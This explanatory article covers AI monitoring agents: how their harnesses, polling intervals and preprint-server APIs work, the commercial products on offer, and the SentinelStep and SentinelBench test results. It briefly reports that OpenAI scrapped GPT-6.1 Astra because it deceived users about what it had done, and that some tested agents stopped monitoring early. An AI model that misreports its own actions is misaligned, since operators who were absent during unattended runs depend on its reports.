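# Monitoring agents that wait, watch and act over days or months: design, reliability and oversight

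## What a monitoring agent is and what happens in one run

A monitoring agent is an AI system with a standing task. It waits for something outside its control to change and acts when the change meets a condition someone has set. People use these agents to watch inboxes, software projects, news topics and the scientific literature. The agents are inactive most of the time. A timer or signal starts a run, which lasts a few minutes, often with nobody present. OpenAI added a simple version to ChatGPT in January 2025, and by late 2026 Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic all offered agents of this general kind.

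Suppose a group of cancer researchers works on CAR-T therapies, in which doctors re-engineer a patient's own immune cells to attack a tumour. The group keeps a summary of the evidence, and new results tend to appear first on preprint servers, sites such as bioRxiv and medRxiv where researchers post papers before peer review. Nobody has time to check them every morning, so the group leader sets up an agent and tells it in plain English to check the servers daily, update the summary when a new paper changes the picture, and email the people concerned. The group leader is the agent's operator, the person it works for. The watch condition, which describes what the agent is waiting for, is "when a new paper changes the picture", and it is vague.

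### One run, step by step

At seven in the morning a timer goes off. This is an event, meaning anything that wakes the agent or that the agent should notice. This step involves no AI. The timer is part of the harness, the ordinary software that wakes the model, gives it tools and stores its results.

The harness then calls a language model, a program, trained on a very large body of text, that takes in text and produces more. On its own, the model can't open a web page, and it keeps nothing from earlier calls. The harness turns it into an agent by running it in a loop with a list of tools, actions that software can carry out, such as searching bioRxiv, opening a file or drafting an email. The model writes a request for a tool, the harness carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model reads the result and makes its next request. This repeats until the model writes that it has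 finished. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) uses "session" for the transcript of messages and tool calls that builds up during the loop, and "run" for all the work between waking and going back to sleep.

Before the model starts work, the harness loads the group leader's instruction, the current evidence summary, the notes from earlier runs and the list of papers the agent has already handled. The notes and the list are part of the stored state, which is what the harness keeps outside the model between runs. Everything loaded has to fit into the context window, the text the model can take into account at one time. After six months there will be more history than is worth loading, so the harness has to choose what to include. If it leaves out the note about last month's decision, the model will work as though nobody had made that decision.

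The model then requests everything posted since the last run. Suppose it receives forty abstracts and sets aside thirty-six as irrelevant. Of the remaining four papers, one is a review with no new data, two report work in mice, and one is a clinical trial that found shorter remissions than the group's summary reports. The model requests the full text of the trial, compares it with the summary, and decides that the trial meets the watch condition.

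The agent can make two kinds of error at this step. Emailing everybody about the review article would be a false alarm, because the article does not meet the condition. Dismissing the trial would be a missed event, which is much harder to discover because nobody receives an email that could reveal the mistake.

The model then rewrites a paragraph of the summary, adds the reference and drafts an email to the two clinicians in the group. If the group leader has given it permission, the agent sends the email; otherwise the email stays in a drafts folder. Next, the agent saves its state: the identifiers of all forty papers, a record of whom it told what, and a note that the trial's authors expect longer follow-up data in the spring. The session ends and the harness stops calling the model.

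The reaction time is the time from the trial appearing on the server to the agent finishing its response. A paper posted at five past seven waits almost a full day for the next check. Checking the server (polling) more often, or having the server send the agent a message (a push notification), would shorten the wait.

Anthropic's guide says that an always-on agent "is not actually 'always on'". It uses no model time while it sleeps. The timer, instructions and saved text that remain between runs, along with the harness around them, have to last for months. The guide lists the parts around the model as an event inbox, timers, memory, permissions and an outbox.

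Yiru, a researcher interested in computational immunology and tumours, built a real system close to the invented one and described it in *How the Research Radar Works*. At 09:15 each day a timer starts a task on Yiru's computer. The task collects the past 24 hours' unread entries from more than twenty journal and preprint feeds, then sends their titles and abstracts to a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, along with a description of Yiru's research interests. The model picks 13 to 15 papers and writes a short reason for each, and the software publishes the list as a web page. At 10:00 a second task checks the file for errors. Yiru added this check after the model left out a closing delimiter and the entire page came up blank. At the time of writing, the check had run without trouble for only a week.

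The Research Radar is barely an agent by a strict definition, because the model gets only one call and the script fixes in advance what the model reads and where its output goes. Yiru also chose not to let it add papers to the reference library or delete anything. Still, the model makes the same kind of judgement as a fuller agent would. Yiru found that a bare "relevant" or "irrelevant" was too little to act on. A score was not much better, since it wasn't clear what the difference between an 8 and a 9 meant. A written reason made it quick to decide whether to open the paper. The design also has a weakness outside the model. The script looks back only 24 hours, so if the computer is off one morning, some papers might never be checked.

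### Long jobs and fixed alerts

An agent that works for a very long time on a single job, such as translating a large program into another programming language over a day and a night, faces a different problem. The program and anything else that matters to the job stay more or less as the agent left them until it acts again. The preprint agent has to respond to changes that happen while it is inactive, and its job has no end point.

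*Agents in the Large* (Dou, Jia and colleagues, 2026) draws a related distinction between long-horizon tasks and "long-lived settings". A long-horizon task has one objective and ends when that objective is resolved, however many hours it takes. A long-lived setting spans many objectives and outlasts each of them. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that recent agents have run for tens of hours on one complex task, but argue that this still falls short of what they call persistent agency. In the research group, emailing the clinicians about one trial is a bounded piece of work. If a clinician replies, "please stop sending me mouse studies", that correction has to govern every later run, even if the run that receives it contains no mouse studies. Dou and colleagues use the term "lifecycle tasks" for work like this, which maintains the conditions that later tasks depend on. Their persistent agent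 is more ambitious than a monitoring agent, since it also revises its own procedures and prepares for needs that the user hasn't voiced.

A keyword alert also waits for something to happen, but it applies a fixed rule and only sends a link. An alert for "CAR-T" will deliver every review, commentary and mouse study containing the phrase, and will miss a trial paper that uses "engineered T cells" throughout. But it costs almost nothing, and the group can work out in advance exactly what will trigger it. They can't do that for an agent told to report "when a new paper changes the picture". The group leader is giving up predictability in exchange for judgement, which is worthwhile only if the agent's judgement proves reliable.

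Monitoring agents descend from simpler tools. Cron, a scheduler that came with the Unix operating system in the 1970s, runs a command at set times. Administrators still use it to run small scripts that check something and send an email if it looks wrong. *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you*, a news report on OpenAI's ChatGPT Work, called the product's scheduled tasks "a souped-up version of cron jobs". RSS, which dates from 1999, lets a website publish a machine-readable list of its newest items for other programs to collect, and email alerts send people new results for a saved search. Yiru tried RSS readers, email alerts and keyword searches before building the Research Radar, but still had to do all the screening. Yiru now uses RSS only to gather the papers.

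### What is on offer in late 2026

Anthropic attributes the recent products to models that cost less and are better at judging what a user wants and when to check in. It reports that Claude Opus 5.5 cost 78% less per solved task than Opus 5 on one benchmark of long coding tasks, and 40% less on typical workloads. This is indirect evidence at best, because long coding tasks differ from months of waiting. A set of personal notes, *Gemini Spark* (2026), lists the launch of Google's agent in May 2026 and of five rivals between August and 21 October: Grok Bot, Meta's Muse, Microsoft's Autopilot, OpenAI's dots and Anthropic's Claude Duet.

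For somebody who wants to leave an agent alone, the products differ most in what happens when it reaches a step with consequences.

Elicit, which makes software for literature research, launched Routines on 30 September 2026. *Introducing Routines* (Annamalai, 2026) gives a hypothetical example much like the preprint agent, in which a user asks to receive relevant new evidence on CAR-T therapies every Monday, with an updated summary and an account of what changed. The agent proposes instructions and a daily or weekly schedule, and the user can edit both before switching it on. It then searches for evidence, assesses it and updates the document by itself, and the user can inspect the sources and question a finding afterwards. Elicit's older Alerts only told people that new papers existed. In this example, a mistake would appear in the group's own summary, where somebody may catch it. Scouts,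 which the startup Yutori launched in 2025, also mainly report back. They watch the web for whatever the user describes and send an email when they find it.

ChatGPT's scheduled tasks were at first little more than timed prompts, such as a daily reminder to practise guitar or an overview of the financial news at market close (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI gave the tasks their own page in June 2026 (Bonifacic, 2026, *ChatGPT now has a hub for scheduled tasks*). *ChatGPT just got a feature you'll actually use every day* (Sood, 2026) described the new ability to watch a topic and alert the user to meaningful developments.

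OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, the current help page, sets out the limits:

- Free accounts can run a task once a day, and eligible paid plans once an hour.
- An account can have between 3 and 15 active tasks, depending on the plan.
- On most paid plans, tasks can also respond to events in Gmail, Slack or the code-hosting site GitHub, up to 30 times an hour across all of a user's tasks.

A monitoring task can use information from its previous runs and stop when it meets a defined end condition. It can read and summarise without anyone present. An action that sends a message or changes outside data may require approval, in which case the task pauses until the user reviews it. This precaution is sensible, but the task stops monitoring while it is paused. If the group leader is on holiday when the agent needs approval to send an email, the agent may not read next week's trial.

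OpenAI's dots, launched on 29 September 2026, do more without being asked. Riley (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* that each dot has its own cloud computer. In *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, Reynar (2026), who works on a competing product, quotes OpenAI's description of a dot using its spare time to read the user's connected apps with read-only tools and look for ways to help. One early tester's dot noticed that he had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice, and sent it after he approved it. Nobody had written a watch condition about invoices. That is impressive, but a false alarm is hard to define without a stated condition to check the agent's action against.

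The journalist Casey Newton briefly tried a dot before the launch. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), the dot declined a radio invitation that clashed with Newton's schedule, drafted an email to a lawyer and answered a bookkeeper's questions. Newton was impressed. A day before the launch, though, OpenAI had announced that it was scrapping a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done. Dots run on the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI considers much better aligned. Such deception would be a serious fault in a monitoring agent, because an operator who was asleep during a run learns what happened largely from the agent's own report.

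Google announced Gemini Spark on 19 May 2026. It runs in Google's cloud and keeps working when the user's laptop is shut. In a demonstration described by Gizmodo (2026), Spark updated a document listing block-party guests and their dishes as new emails came in. Google wrote in *The Gemini app becomes more agentic, delivering proactive, 24/7 help* (2026) that it had designed Spark to ask before high-stakes actions like spending money or sending emails. But its help page *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps* warns that if a schedule runs while the user is offline, the user may not be able to stop an unintended action. Another help page, *Create & manage schedules for tasks in Gemini Spark*, advises against relying on monitors for anything time-critical, such as catching tickets the moment they go on sale. According to the personal notes on Spark, a schedule skips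 its run if 15 tasks are already running, and Google renamed the product "Task" in October. Google's product page now uses the name "Tasks in Gemini".

Routines in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, take the opposite approach to approval. A routine is a saved prompt with code repositories and connected services attached. It starts on a schedule (at most once an hour), on a call from other software, or on a GitHub event. In its documentation from May 2026, when routines were still a research preview, Anthropic states that a run has no approval prompts. The agent can run commands and use every service attached to the routine. A new routine includes all the user's connected services unless the user removes some. Anything the agent does through them appears under the user's name.

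The limits on what a routine does have to come from how it is set up. By default, for example, it can save code changes only to separate branches marked as Claude's. Several of Anthropic's suggested uses also end with something for a person to check. In one, an error alert starts a run, the agent looks for the cause and drafts a fix, and an engineer reviews the draft. But if the research group built its preprint agent as a routine and connected the group leader's email, the agent could email the clinicians from the leader's address before anyone had read the message.

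OpenClaw is open-source software that people run on their own machines. *Vibe Check* (Shipper, 2026) groups it with dots as a persistent agent. What OpenClaw may do unattended depends mostly on the access its owner has given it.

These descriptions come mostly from the agents' makers and cover what the agents can do. Yiru's week and Newton's short trial are the closest thing here to a track record. Before handing over the summary and the email account, the group leader needs to know whether the agent will work for months. In June, it should still pick out the right papers, keep track of what it has already handled, and go back for the follow-up data that the trial's researchers expected in the spring. The group leader also needs to know who keeps the agent in check when it reads other people's work and writes to colleagues in the group leader's name while nobody is watching.

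## How the agent notices that something has changed

With polling, the preprint agent's harness compares the server's current list of papers with the list from the previous check. With a push notification, also called a webhook, the server sends a message when there is a new paper, so the harness doesn't have to compare lists. A scheduled digest is slow polling that reports everything new in one batch at a fixed time.

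Polling works with almost any source, because the agent only needs to be able to read it. But most checks find nothing new, and the operator still pays for them. The agent also misses anything that appears and disappears between two checks.

Push notifications eliminate empty checks and most of the delay, but few sources offer them, and some notifications never start a run. Anthropic caps the number of GitHub events that can trigger a routine each hour and drops any above the cap. Each event also starts its own session, so two updates to the same code a minute apart start two sessions that share no context. Infrequent polling is a sensible backup. Anthropic lets a routine have both a GitHub trigger and a nightly schedule, and the nightly run can pick up any dropped events.

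*A new AI-based recommendation system for preprints* (Alibert and Marques, 2026) describes a weekly digest from the University of Bern. It estimates that about 1,000 new preprints appear in the exact sciences each day. Every Monday, the system emails each user the three most relevant papers of the previous week, followed by a ranked list of everything else in the user's field. A paper that comes out on a Tuesday waits six days, and users get three recommendations even in a week when nothing important appeared. But the fixed schedule helps users notice failures, because if Monday's email doesn't arrive, they know that something has broken. When an agent writes only when it finds something, the user can't tell whether an empty inbox means a quiet month or a broken agent.

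### How often to check

If the agent checks every D hours and a paper is equally likely to appear at any moment between checks, the wait until the next check ranges from zero to D hours and averages D/2. For a daily check, the average is 12 hours.

An agent that checks every D hours will catch any condition that lasts at least D hours. If a condition lasts d hours, where d is less than D, the agent will catch it with probability d/D. For example, if returned concert tickets stay on sale for 20 minutes, an agent that polls hourly has a one in three chance of catching each batch, so Google's advice not to rely on its monitors for tickets looks sound.

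Checking more often costs more, so there is a best interval. Let c be the cost of one check, r the number of relevant events per hour, and w the cost of each hour of delay. Checking then costs c/D per hour. Delay costs r·w·D/2 per hour, because each of the r events waits D/2 hours on average. The total is

c/D + r·w·D/2

and it is lowest where its slope is zero, at −c/D² + r·w/2 = 0. Solving for D gives

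D = √(2c/(r·w)).

If a check costs $0.05, one relevant event arrives per day (r = 1/24) and an hour of delay costs $0.10, then D = √24, or about 4.9 hours.

| Time between checks | Checks, per day | Delay, per day | Total, per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $1.20 | $0.05 | $1.25 |
| 4.9 hours | $0.245 | $0.245 | $0.49 |
| 24 hours | $0.05 | $1.20 | $1.25 |
| 1 week | $0.01 | $8.40 | $8.41 |

Nobody in the research group knows what an hour of delay costs, but a rough guess is enough because the formula takes a square root. If the group leader's guess for w is four times too low, the interval is twice as long as it should be, and the total cost is only 25% above the minimum. The definition of an event matters more. Most of the forty abstracts that arrive each morning are irrelevant, and r should include only papers that change the group's understanding of the field. If one such paper arrives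 each month, the best interval is about 27 hours, so the daily check is close to right.

The formula also assumes that every hour of delay does the same harm, so it doesn't suit a grant deadline, where the first week of delay may do no harm but the last hour may make the application too late.

### Why long transcripts get expensive

The five cents per check is a constant only if the agent starts afresh each time. Suppose instead that it stays in one long session and each check adds k tokens (words or parts of words, the units in which companies charge for language models) to the transcript. The model has to reread the whole transcript at every check. It reads k tokens the first time, 2k the second and n·k at check number n, which adds up to

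k·(1 + 2 + … + n) = k·n(n+1)/2.

If each check adds 2,000 tokens and the model rereads the full history every time, it reads 10.1 million tokens over 100 checks. At one check every 4.9 hours, that takes about 20 days. If the harness starts a fresh session for each check, the model reads only 200,000 tokens. In practice, each fresh session also has to load the instructions and notes. If they take up 5,000 tokens, the total is 700,000. Designs such as Microsoft's SentinelStep aim to avoid rereading an ever-longer history.

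With prompt caching, the provider stores its processing of text it has already handled and charges less when a new request begins with the same text. Suppose a stored token costs a tenth as much as a new one. The 200,000 new tokens still cost full price, while the 9.9 million repeated ones cost as much as 990,000 new ones. The total is equivalent to 1.19 million new tokens, about six times the cost of the bare fresh starts, and it still grows with the square of the number of checks. If the cache expires while the agent sleeps for five hours, the provider charges full price for all the text in the next check.

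Running the model only when there is something to judge uses even fewer tokens. Yiru's pipeline in *How the Research Radar Works* uses an ordinary RSS reader to track which papers are new. Comparing two lists of identifiers takes no tokens. Since other software can start one of Anthropic's routines, a small script could do the polling and wake the agent only when the list has changed. This works well for preprints because they have identifiers, but on an ordinary web page, a script that looks for any difference will wake the agent whenever an advertisement changes.

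### Watching arXiv

Suppose the group also watches arXiv, the main preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science, for computational work on immune cells. According to its timetable, *Availability of submissions*, arXiv announces new papers at 20:00 US Eastern time from Sunday to Thursday, with a submission cut-off at 14:00. A paper that arrives just before the cut-off on a Tuesday appears in six hours, but one that arrives just after the cut-off on a Thursday or Friday takes about 78 hours.

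An agent that checks at a fixed time after each announcement has the same delay every time, rather than an average delay of D/2. It needs only five checks a week, while an hourly agent would make 168 and find the same papers.

The right time to check depends on how the agent reads the server. arXiv updates its catalogue for harvesting programs at about 22:30, according to *Open Archives Initiative (OAI)*, and its RSS feeds at midnight, according to *RSS news feeds*. The search API, which lets programs query the server, lags behind the announcement, and arXiv's staff recommend waiting until after midnight to use it. A check at 01:00 Eastern would suit all three. That is 06:00 in London, an hour before the agent's usual run.

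An agent that runs at the right time can still miss papers if it searches the wrong dates. In a forum thread that Pavlov (2024) started, *What is the best way to get articles for the current day*, another developer described a computer-vision paper that appeared in arXiv's list of recent papers on 14 January 2025. The developer searched for papers submitted from 12 to 15 January and didn't find it, because the search API searches by submission date and the paper had been submitted on Friday the 10th. It had arrived at 15:43 Eastern time, after the cut-off, so it went into Monday's announcement. An agent that searched every morning for the previous day's submissions would never have found it, because the paper wasn't yet searchable on Saturday and its submission date was outside the search range by Tuesday.

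The remedy is to make the query windows overlap. If a paper can take L hours to become searchable and the agent checks every D hours, the window has to reach back at least L + D hours, because the agent may not be able to find the paper until that long after its submission date. For arXiv, L is about 82 hours in an ordinary week, with 78 until the announcement and four more until midnight. A daily agent therefore needs a window of at least 106 hours, or nearly four and a half days. Holidays and moderation lengthen the delay. The blog post *9th of July 2026* (2026) describes a preprint that its author expected to see online the next day and found "on hold" a few days later. A two-week window would be safer. The agent will then receive most papers many times, so the harness has to remove the ones already handled.

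RSS feeds avoid the date problem because they carry the announcement date. In the forum thread *Filtering for the daily announced papers*, a member of arXiv's staff recommended them to anyone who wants only what is new, but warned that they keep no history. An agent that is down for a day therefore can't recover that day's list from the feed. An operator could use the feed every day and run a weekly search over a long date range to fill any gaps.

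When authors replace a preprint, arXiv raises the version number and keeps the identifier. An agent that sorts by the wrong date will mistake old papers for new ones. Beckenbach (2025), in *created timestamp in OAI-PMH*, found that the harvesting service gave a 2021 paper a "created" date of June 2025, because it returns the date of the latest version. A new "updated" date doesn't always mean that the paper has changed, either. Rutar (2025) reported in *API Response has incorrect "updated" date* that one paper's date had moved by several months with no new version, probably because someone edited the journal reference.

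The opposite mistake, missing a real update, is worse for the research group. The CAR-T trial team expects longer follow-up data in the spring and may well post it as version 2 of the same preprint. If the harness discards every identifier it has seen before, it will discard the result the agent was waiting for. It should store the version number with the identifier and compare both.

Sometimes the server gives a wrong answer that looks normal. In November, Lukyanenko (2025) reported in *Date-based search returning 0 responses* that a request for the day's arXiv records had returned none. arXiv's cache had apparently stored the empty answer before the day's announcement and kept serving it. After a fix, the same request returned about 1,700 records, but the problem came back and was still there in January. The request had set both a start date and an end date, the second of which arXiv's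 guide advises harvesters to leave out. In the same month, another user in Rutar's thread asked for the newest papers in quantum physics and got papers from 2020. arXiv fixed that within days.

An agent would probably have reported "nothing new" in either case. A few lines of ordinary code can catch such faults. Zero records on a night when arXiv has announced papers should raise an error, and so should a "newest" paper that is five years old. The code needs arXiv's calendar, or it will raise a false alarm every Saturday, when no papers are announced.

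### Watching bioRxiv and medRxiv

The group's main sources, bioRxiv and medRxiv, share an API that answers requests but never sends notifications. According to bioRxiv's documentation, a program can request papers from a range of dates, papers from the last few days, the most recent papers or a single paper, and can filter a date range by subject category. It can't search by keyword, so a user has to download all the records for a period and search them afterwards, according to the documentation for medrxivr, a software package for working with these servers. Choosing a category makes the download smaller, but choosing immunology would miss a CAR-T study filed under cancer biology.

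The connector that gives Claude access to bioRxiv and medRxiv uses the same API. Anthropic's *Using the bioRxiv and medRxiv Connector in Claude* suggests asking for "the most recent cancer immunotherapy preprints on bioRxiv". The search tool accepts only dates and categories, so the model has to pick out the immunotherapy papers from the results, and it may miss some if it fetches too few records.

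The API delivers those records in batches, and an agent that assumes the wrong batch size can miss papers. bioRxiv's documentation gives 30 records per request and medRxiv's gives 100. Zitnik Lab's *Biorxiv Ext Tools*, written for people who build agents, warns that the live service returns 30 and that programs shouldn't move forward by a fixed 100. A program that did so would read records 1 to 30, then 101 to 130, and so on, missing 70% of the papers without any error message. The safe method is to move forward by the number of records actually received and compare the final count with the total that the server reports. That total includes revised papers, so it will be higher than the number of new ones.

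### The load on the servers

arXiv allows one request every three seconds over a single connection, and the limit covers all the machines under one user's control. A daily agent needs only a handful of requests, so it should never come near this. Small users have met refusals all the same. In November 2025 Idrissi (2025), in *Rate exceeded?*, reported one for a script that fetched two or three papers a day, and arXiv replied that this usage was fine. Anthony (2026), in *API access blocked*, had the same trouble with a small tool for daily or weekly use, though a malformed query had probably contributed.

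In late February 2026, arXiv began refusing requests from a literature-review agent run by Sethupathi (2026). Each copy of the agent waited three to four seconds between requests, but several ran at once, so together they may well have exceeded the limit. That doesn't explain the refusals reported by others in the thread, one of whom had waited five minutes between requests. In June arXiv explained that a newer, system-wide limit was also in force, and fixed it the same day. Refusals returned in September. In October two users reported that the server sometimes refused the first request after a long idle period, which should worry anyone who runs a monitoring agent. arXiv confirmed that both users were well within the limit.

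When a source such as arXiv is busy and refuses a check, the harness has to record that the check did not happen. It should try again later, waiting longer after each failure, and should move its "last checked" date forward only after it receives a complete answer. Otherwise, later checks will skip the period that the refused check should have covered, leaving a permanent gap in the group's evidence.

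The refusals are a response to heavy traffic. In *Quick Update on API Usage and Rate Limits*, Maltzan (2026) told users in May that usage of arXiv's API was very high, that any increase in the limits would have to wait, and that a future replacement for the API would probably require each user to have a key. Three weeks later, in *Rate limit issue*, Maltzan (2026) attributed several days of slow replies and refusals to a rise in traffic, which arXiv had answered with new limits on the traffic responsible.

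Other repositories have had worse problems. Shearer and Walk (2025), in *The impact of AI bots and crawlers on open repositories*, surveyed members of COAR, an international association of open-access repositories, and received 66 responses. More than 90% of respondents had problems with aggressive bots, often several times a week, according to a summary by Amell (2025). The true share may be lower, because repositories with bot problems had more reason to respond. Notes from a June 2026 session, Texas Digital Library's *Battlesbots for Repositories* (2026), describe a problem that is getting steadily worse and a university repository that at one stage crashed every night.

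Monitoring agents' share of this is unknown. COAR's survey covered bots of every kind, and much of the concern is about companies that copy whole collections to train models. The Centre for Humanitarian Data (2026) reports that traffic from AI bots and crawlers almost quadrupled in 2025, while overall internet traffic grew by 19%, but its figure combines training crawlers with bots that carry out tasks for users. One agent that reads a few pages a day adds a negligible burden. But James MacGregor of the Canadian Research Knowledge Network, whose comments appear in Amell's report, points out that AI has made it trivially easy to write a script that collects web pages, while people who don't program have no easy way to ensure that it behaves responsibly.

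UKSG's *Mitigating the impact of AI bots* (2026) notes that some defences against bots also keep out legitimate users, both people and machines. The Texas repositories now rely on an invisible test of whether a visitor is using a real browser. A simple polling script will usually fail such a test, and if it treats the test page as the list of papers, it may detect no change.

In the interval formula, c includes only what the agent's operator pays. If each check also costs the server's owner s, the best interval overall is √(2(c+s)/(r·w)). Replacing the model with a script brings c close to zero, so an operator who ignores s will want to poll almost constantly. If 10,000 research groups each polled arXiv every hour, it would receive 240,000 requests a day for a list that changes five times a week.

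A push notification would replace this polling with one message per group each time arXiv announces new papers. That would help more than either of the suggestions two users made in reply to Maltzan's announcement in May: one said arXiv should charge the AI companies, and the other that it should offer a connection designed for agents. arXiv already sends subscribers something similar, a daily email of new papers. ChatGPT's scheduled tasks can start when a message arrives in Gmail, so a group that uses them could start its agent when that email arrives instead of polling arXiv.

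## Designs for waiting, and how they did in tests

A well-chosen interval helps only if the agent keeps to it. In October 2025, Microsoft Research's *Tell me when* described agents that could read email and look up prices but failed when users asked them to watch an inbox for a reply or follow a price for several days. Some gave up after a few attempts, while others checked so often that they used up their context windows.

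Both failures happen because the agent's loop has no built-in pause. If the reply hasn't arrived, the model can only check again immediately or stop, unless its tools or harness include a way to wait.

### SentinelStep

Microsoft's remedy, SentinelStep, is part of a research prototype called Magentic-UI. In Magentic-UI, a coordinating model drafts a plan, the user edits it, and specialised agents carry out the steps. A monitoring step consists of a condition, the actions that collect the information, and the interval between checks. At each check, an agent performs the actions and the coordinating model decides whether the condition holds. If it doesn't, the model schedules the next check. For the preprint agent, the action would be to open the list of new papers, the condition would be that one of them changes the current understanding of the topic, and the interval would be a day.

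SentinelStep estimates the first interval between checks from the task, so it checks an inbox more often than a company's quarterly earnings, and then adjusts the interval as it goes. To keep the context window from filling up, it saves the agent's state after the first check and returns to that state for every later one. The hundredth check therefore starts with the same short history as the second, and the agent doesn't have to reread a growing transcript. The saved state can include a starting value, such as the number of papers on a list when the task began. But the agent won't remember at the forty-first check what it noticed at the fortieth unless another part of the system has stored it.

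Such a design is difficult to test on real websites because some events happen only once. After a software project on GitHub reaches 10,000 stars (users' bookmarks), nobody can repeat the test with a second agent. Microsoft's researchers instead built imitation websites with 28 scenarios in which the tester decides when the event happens. For waits of up to a minute, success rates were high with or without SentinelStep. SentinelStep raised the success rate from 5.6% to 33.3% for one-hour waits and from 5.6% to 38.9% for two-hour waits.

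This is a large improvement, but the agent still failed about two-thirds of the time. The percentages match 1, 6 and 7 successes in 18 attempts, so the test was probably small, and the apparent gain between one hour and two hours may come from a single success.

### SentinelBench

The full benchmark, *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026), followed in June. It has 100 tasks on ten imitation websites, including an email service, a team chat, a stock-trading site and an academic search engine. Each site plays back a script of events, so emails arrive and share prices move regardless of what the agent does. A task lasts ten minutes by default, and the event the agent is waiting for happens at a random point in that time.

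- In 38 passive tasks, the agent only has to watch and report, for example when a share reaches $520.
- In 42 active tasks, it also has to do something, either to find the information or to respond to it. One task asks the agent to read the abstracts of new papers, save one that mentions "downstream tasks" to the user's library, and tell the user.
- In 20 tasks, the condition never comes true. In one of these, the user asks to hear about any alert on cold fusion, and none arrives.

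Of the 80 tasks with an event, 41 have an absolute condition, such as "at least 2,000 stars", which the agent can check by looking at the page once. The other 39 have a relative condition, such as 200 more stars than now, so the agent has to remember the starting count.

The agent signals that it has finished by opening a contact form. It passes a passive task if it opens the form at any time after the event. An active task also requires the site's database to be in the right state, such as having the paper saved in the library. The agent passes a never-triggered task only if it hasn't opened the form by the end. Reaction time is the time between the event and the opening of the form, counted only for successful tasks.

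Without the never-triggered tasks, an agent could pass most of the passive ones by reporting success at nine and a half minutes without looking at anything. With them, the same agent would fail 20 tasks. A guess still counts as a success if it happens to come after the event, so the passive scores may include a few lucky guesses. An agent that watched for ten minutes and never reported anything would score 20 out of 100.

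### Sleep and wait_for

Maldaner and colleagues gave the same browser agent two different ways to wait. The first, sleep, pauses for a number of seconds that the model chooses. The agent then gets a fresh screenshot and decides what to do next. The second, wait_for, takes a condition in plain language and a time limit, such as "a new email to arrive" and 300 seconds. It works as follows:

1. The tool saves the text of the page as a baseline.
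2. Once a second, it reads the page again and compares the text with the baseline. Ordinary code does this and produces blocks of changed text.
3. It discards any block that the model has already seen.
4. If a new block remains, it asks the model whether the change meets the condition. At least ten seconds must pass between these questions. The gap doubles after each "no", up to a minute, so a busy page can't cause a model call every second.
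5. If the model answers yes, the tool returns control to the agent with the model's explanation. Otherwise it goes on comparing.
6. It reloads the page after three minutes, again after another six, and then every eight, in case the page doesn't update by itself.
7. At the time limit, it reloads the page once more and asks the model about all the differences from the baseline. If there are none, it reports that nothing changed, without calling the model.

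Code constantly checks the page, and the model judges only what is new. The tool compares each reading with the original page, so three emails that arrive one after another at the top of an inbox appear as a single block, and the model can count them.

The algorithm can miss the email if it arrives in the seconds between the agent's last screenshot and the saving of the baseline. The baseline then already contains the email, so the tool never treats it as a change, and the agent would find it only when it looked at the page again after the time limit. Asking the model about the baseline before starting to compare would fix this.

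### The results

The researchers tested GPT-5.4 at its low reasoning setting, the much older GPT-4o, and Qwen 3.5:9B, a model small enough to run on a local machine.

| Model and tool | All 100 tasks | Passive | Active | Never triggered | Median cost per task | Median reaction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, wait_for | 75 | 92% | 50% | 95% | $0.23 | 51.7 s |
| GPT-5.4, sleep | 68 | 76% | 60% | 70% | $1.17 | 42.3 s |
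| GPT-4o, wait_for | 48 | 63% | 12% | 95% | $0.13 | 22.8 s |
| GPT-4o, sleep | 46 | 53% | 14% | 100% | $0.29 | 48.6 s |
| Qwen 3.5:9B, wait_for | 48 | 50% | 24% | 95% | $0.01 | 60.1 s |
| Qwen 3.5:9B, sleep | 49 | 39% | 36% | 95% | $0.02 | 123.8 s |

The overall scores overstate how well the two weaker models did, because 19 or 20 of their passes came from tasks where nothing happened. On the 80 tasks with an event, they solved between 26 and 30. GPT-5.4 solved 56 of these with wait_for and 54 with sleep, so the choice of tool made almost no difference to its total there.

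Most of wait_for's seven-point lead with GPT-5.4 came from the never-triggered tasks, of which it passed 19 with wait_for and 14 with sleep. In the logs, GPT-5.4 with sleep sometimes stopped early even though it recognised that the condition hadn't been met. In one case it opened the contact form to report that it had checked the chats and found no mention of the user. In real use, the operator would get a truthful message, but the agent would have stopped monitoring the chats.

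Sleep gives the model more chances to stop too early. GPT-5.4 made a median of 19.5 tool calls per task with sleep and 6 with wait_for, and it could decide to stop after each call. If the chance of wrongly stopping were 2% each time, the agent would stop early in about a third of tasks with 20 decisions and about a ninth of tasks with six.

On active tasks, all three models did worse with wait_for than with sleep. GPT-5.4 solved 21 of the 42 tasks with wait_for and 25 with sleep. The gap could be chance, but a plausible reason is that wait_for watches the text of a single page, while the information in active tasks is often elsewhere. In one chat task, the agent has to report a new file, but attachments don't show in the sidebar. If the agent calls wait_for with the condition "someone sends a file" while the sidebar is open, the tool may detect a new message but report that the condition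 hasn't been met. An agent that wakes from a sleep can click through the conversations. A better use of wait_for would be to wait for any new message and then open it.

Whether a condition was absolute or relative affected the models differently. With wait_for, GPT-4o solved 50% of the absolute tasks but only 23% of the relative ones, and Qwen also did worse on relative tasks with either tool. GPT-5.4 did slightly better on relative tasks, so remembering a starting value for ten minutes no longer seems to be much of an obstacle.

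Sleep cost about five times as much as wait_for with GPT-5.4 and about twice as much with the other models. The agents chose very short sleeps, often five to ten seconds, or didn't sleep at all. This is the obsessive checking that Microsoft had described eight months earlier. The cost gap therefore partly reflects poorly chosen intervals, and a harness that forced every sleep to last at least a minute might have closed much of it.

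GPT-5.4 was about nine seconds slower to react with wait_for, while the other two models were about twice as fast with it. A model that looks at the screen every few seconds will notice a change soon, whereas the tool can delay reporting one for up to a minute on a busy page, and for several minutes if the page has to be reloaded. Comparing reaction times between models is less informative because Qwen ran on the researchers' own hardware, which was slower, and only five of GPT-4o's successes with wait_for were active tasks, so its reaction time of 22.8 seconds mostly reflects the easy ones.

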